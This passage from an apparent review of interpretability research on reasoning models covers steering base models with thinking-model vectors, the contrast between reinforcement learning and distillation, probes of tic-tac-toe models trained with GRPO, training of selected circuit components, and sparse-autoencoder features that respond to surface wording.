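| R1-Distill-32B | distillation | 61.0 | 66.4 | 97.5 | 20% |
| QwQ-32B | SFT, then reinforcement learning | 60.9 | 66.3 | 98.3 | 20% |

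For the four models trained by reinforcement learning, the hybrid closed about 76% of the gap on average while steering only 5% to 12% of tokens. The paper reports 11% for distillation, but its detailed results average 8% for the four distilled models and reach 11% only when QwQ-32B is included.

In the 2026 version of their paper, Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use reasoning steps it already knows, whereas distillation also teaches new kinds of step. The first version's conclusion was broader, and the survey by Hu and colleagues, which cites that version, summarises it as a claim about reasoning models in general.

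### What the thinking model still contributes

The hybrid cannot work without the thinking model, which runs at every token and determines when to steer and in which direction. The researchers also used the thinking model's solutions to find the vectors and to train the network that sets their strength. The experiment therefore shows that the base model can carry out the steps once the thinking model has chosen them, but not that it could choose them itself.

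In the researchers' own control experiments, randomizing the type of step, the steering points or the vector directions made the method much less effective. The full method closed about 77% of the gap on MATH-500 and GSM8K for ORZ-1.5B and ORZ-32B. Picking the type of step at random reduced this to between 20% and 28%. With steering at random points, the ORZ-32B hybrid closed 28% of the gap and the ORZ-1.5B hybrid did slightly worse than its base model. With random directions instead of the learned vectors, both hybrids did worse than their base models.

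Reasoning well is largely a matter of choosing the right step at the right time, and small improvements in each choice add up over a long solution. "Learning when" is therefore compatible with both composition and amplification, but it is evidence against acquisition, at least for the part of the gap that the hybrid closed. On the harder mathematics problems, the hybrids for the two larger models trained by reinforcement learning closed only 49% to 60% of that gap.

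Some of the gap may also come from how the base models begin their answers, since Wang, Dravid and colleagues raised accuracy sharply just by setting the first two tokens. None of the four control experiments tests how much of the hybrid's gain a good opening would produce. A stricter experiment would start every base model with its best opening, then determine when to steer using a classifier whose only input is the base model's activations.

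The contrast between reinforcement learning and distillation is clearest at 32 billion parameters, where both thinking models started from Qwen2.5-32B and ended with similar scores. The hybrid closed 68% of the gap for the model trained with reinforcement learning and 20% for the distilled model. But the vectors had to reproduce the thinking model's exact next token, and a distilled model has learned the wording of a much larger teacher. A vector could therefore fail because the base model lacks a kind of step or because it would word the step differently. Venhoff and colleagues acknowledge that the low figures might reflect limits of their method, and that their types of step are biased towards mathematics, the only subject in which they measured the hybrids.

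### The same information, used differently

Noughts and crosses (tic-tac-toe) is simple enough to list every position and its best moves. Nagar and Tan (2026), in *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?*, used GRPO to teach the game to three models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters. Before training, the models chose the best move in 0.4% to 8% of positions, even when the researchers forced them to answer in the required format. After training, they chose it in 27% to 76%.

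The researchers then trained probes on Qwen2.5-1.5B's activations at the end of the prompt and scored each probe from 0.5 (chance) to 1 (perfect). The probes for whose turn it was, how far the game had progressed and whether the position was legal all scored 1.000 before and after fine-tuning. Scores for harder concepts, such as whether a player had to block and which boards were rotations or reflections of each other, hardly changed. One fell from 0.861 to 0.856 and another from 0.686 to 0.684.

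Fine-tuning changed how prominent each kind of information was. In layer 12, the activations grouped much more by the stage of the game and much less by whose turn it was. Nagar and Tan conclude that GRPO taught the models to make better use of information already explicit in the prompt, but did not teach them new strategic concepts. The models' behaviour partly supports this. They chose matching moves on mirrored or rotated boards only a little more than half the time, and when the researchers drew the board with characters instead of describing it in words, the best model's accuracy fell from 73% to 44%.

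However, the models learned to choose moves well. With five or more legal moves, Qwen2.5-1.5B picked a best one 63.6% of the time, compared with 39.2% for a random legal move. If the base model already represented some of the strategic situation, training could have taught it to use that information too, and probes would not detect this change. The models also write a chain of thought before moving, and activations recorded before it starts would not capture any strategic reasoning in it.

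To find where the model chooses its move, Nagar and Tan took pairs of boards with different best moves and copied the activations at the answer position from one board's run into the other's. At layer 25 of 28, this changed the move to the source board's best move in 66 of 100 pairs, compared with 12 when the activations came from an unrelated board. Copying at layers 13, 17 or 21 had no effect. Nagar and Tan place the decision in the late layers, but a network's last few layers at the answer position nearly always contain the answer it is about to give. The model could have worked out the move earlier, at other positions in the text, and brought the result to the answer position only after layer 21.

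### Training only the useful components

If a model already has a good circuit for a task, training that circuit alone should be enough to improve the model's performance on the task. *Constructive Circuit Amplification* (Prakash, Ren and colleagues, 2025), which shares a researcher with the experiment with boxes, tested this on four instruction-tuned models. The team generated a correct and an incorrect solution to the same school word problem and located the token where the incorrect one went wrong. They then searched for the heads and neurons whose output, when doubled, made the better token more likely, and trained only those components for 50 steps.

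| Model | Before | Selected components | All components | LoRA on full solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 80.7% | 88.1% | 87.5% | 85.0% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 41.1% | 52.5% | 53.2% | 57.9% |
| OLMo-2-13B | 74.2% | 78.6% | 78.4% | 79.7% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 73.9% | 79.4% | 80.6% | 74.6% |

The selected components made up between 0.17% and 1.59% of the total. Training only these components was enough to improve accuracy and had little effect on tests of other abilities. Letting the same training change any component gave higher accuracy in two of the four models and also did little harm to other abilities, so restricting the training was not clearly better. Most of the benefit seems to come from training on the exact tokens where solutions go wrong. A less careful way of finding those tokens produced smaller gains in every model.

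The test problems also came from the same 100 templates as the training problems, with different names and numbers, so the components could have learned to avoid particular mistakes in particular templates. As with reinforcement learning runs that change few weights, the result shows that a small change is enough to improve the score, but it does not show that the change strengthened a general reasoning circuit.

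### Features that respond to wording

Much of this work depends on naming what a feature or direction represents. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested whether such names were accurate in models from the Gemma and Llama families. For each of 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, they used a common procedure to select the 100 features that differed most between worked reasoning and ordinary web text.

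They then took a few words or short phrases that strongly activated each feature and inserted them into ordinary text that contained no reasoning. Between 45% and 90% of the features in each combination responded, including weak responses. In the 14 combinations reported in most detail, between 23% and 66% responded strongly.

The team used Gemini 3 Pro to test 248 of the remaining features. For each feature, the model generated a hypothesis about what it detected and had up to ten rounds to produce two kinds of counterexamples: text that contained no reasoning but should activate the feature, and paraphrases of real reasoning that should not. None of the 248 features passed. Many responded to phrases such as "Let's break down" or to a formal, explanatory tone.

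Ma and colleagues offer a reason why sparse autoencoders would favour such cues. Training penalises the autoencoder for every feature it uses, so small signals drop out. Suppose all reasoning text shares one cue of strength 1, while the rest of what makes it reasoning also has strength 1 but is spread over 100 directions that vary from text to text. Each direction then has a typical strength of only 0.1. If the penalty subtracts 0.3 from every signal and removes anything smaller, the cue keeps a strength of 0.7 and almost all of the rest disappears.

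The tests are strict, and there is no agreed example of a real reasoning feature to check them against. A thorough search might find a counterexample to almost any description of a single feature. Ma and colleagues also say that their results do not rule out reasoning spread across many features, or features that combine wording with something deeper.

Of the comparisons before and after fine-tuning, their criticism is most serious for those that find circuits by contrasting how two models begin their answers. Nagar and Tan reduced the problem by repeating their analysis with probes on the raw activations instead of an autoencoder, which gave the same result. Venhoff and colleagues used features to sort sentences into types, but judged the vectors by whether the base model solved more problems. That improvement is real even if the vectors are mislabelled. For example, a vector labelled "checking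 a result" might only make the model write "Wait", and writing that word might then lead it to check.
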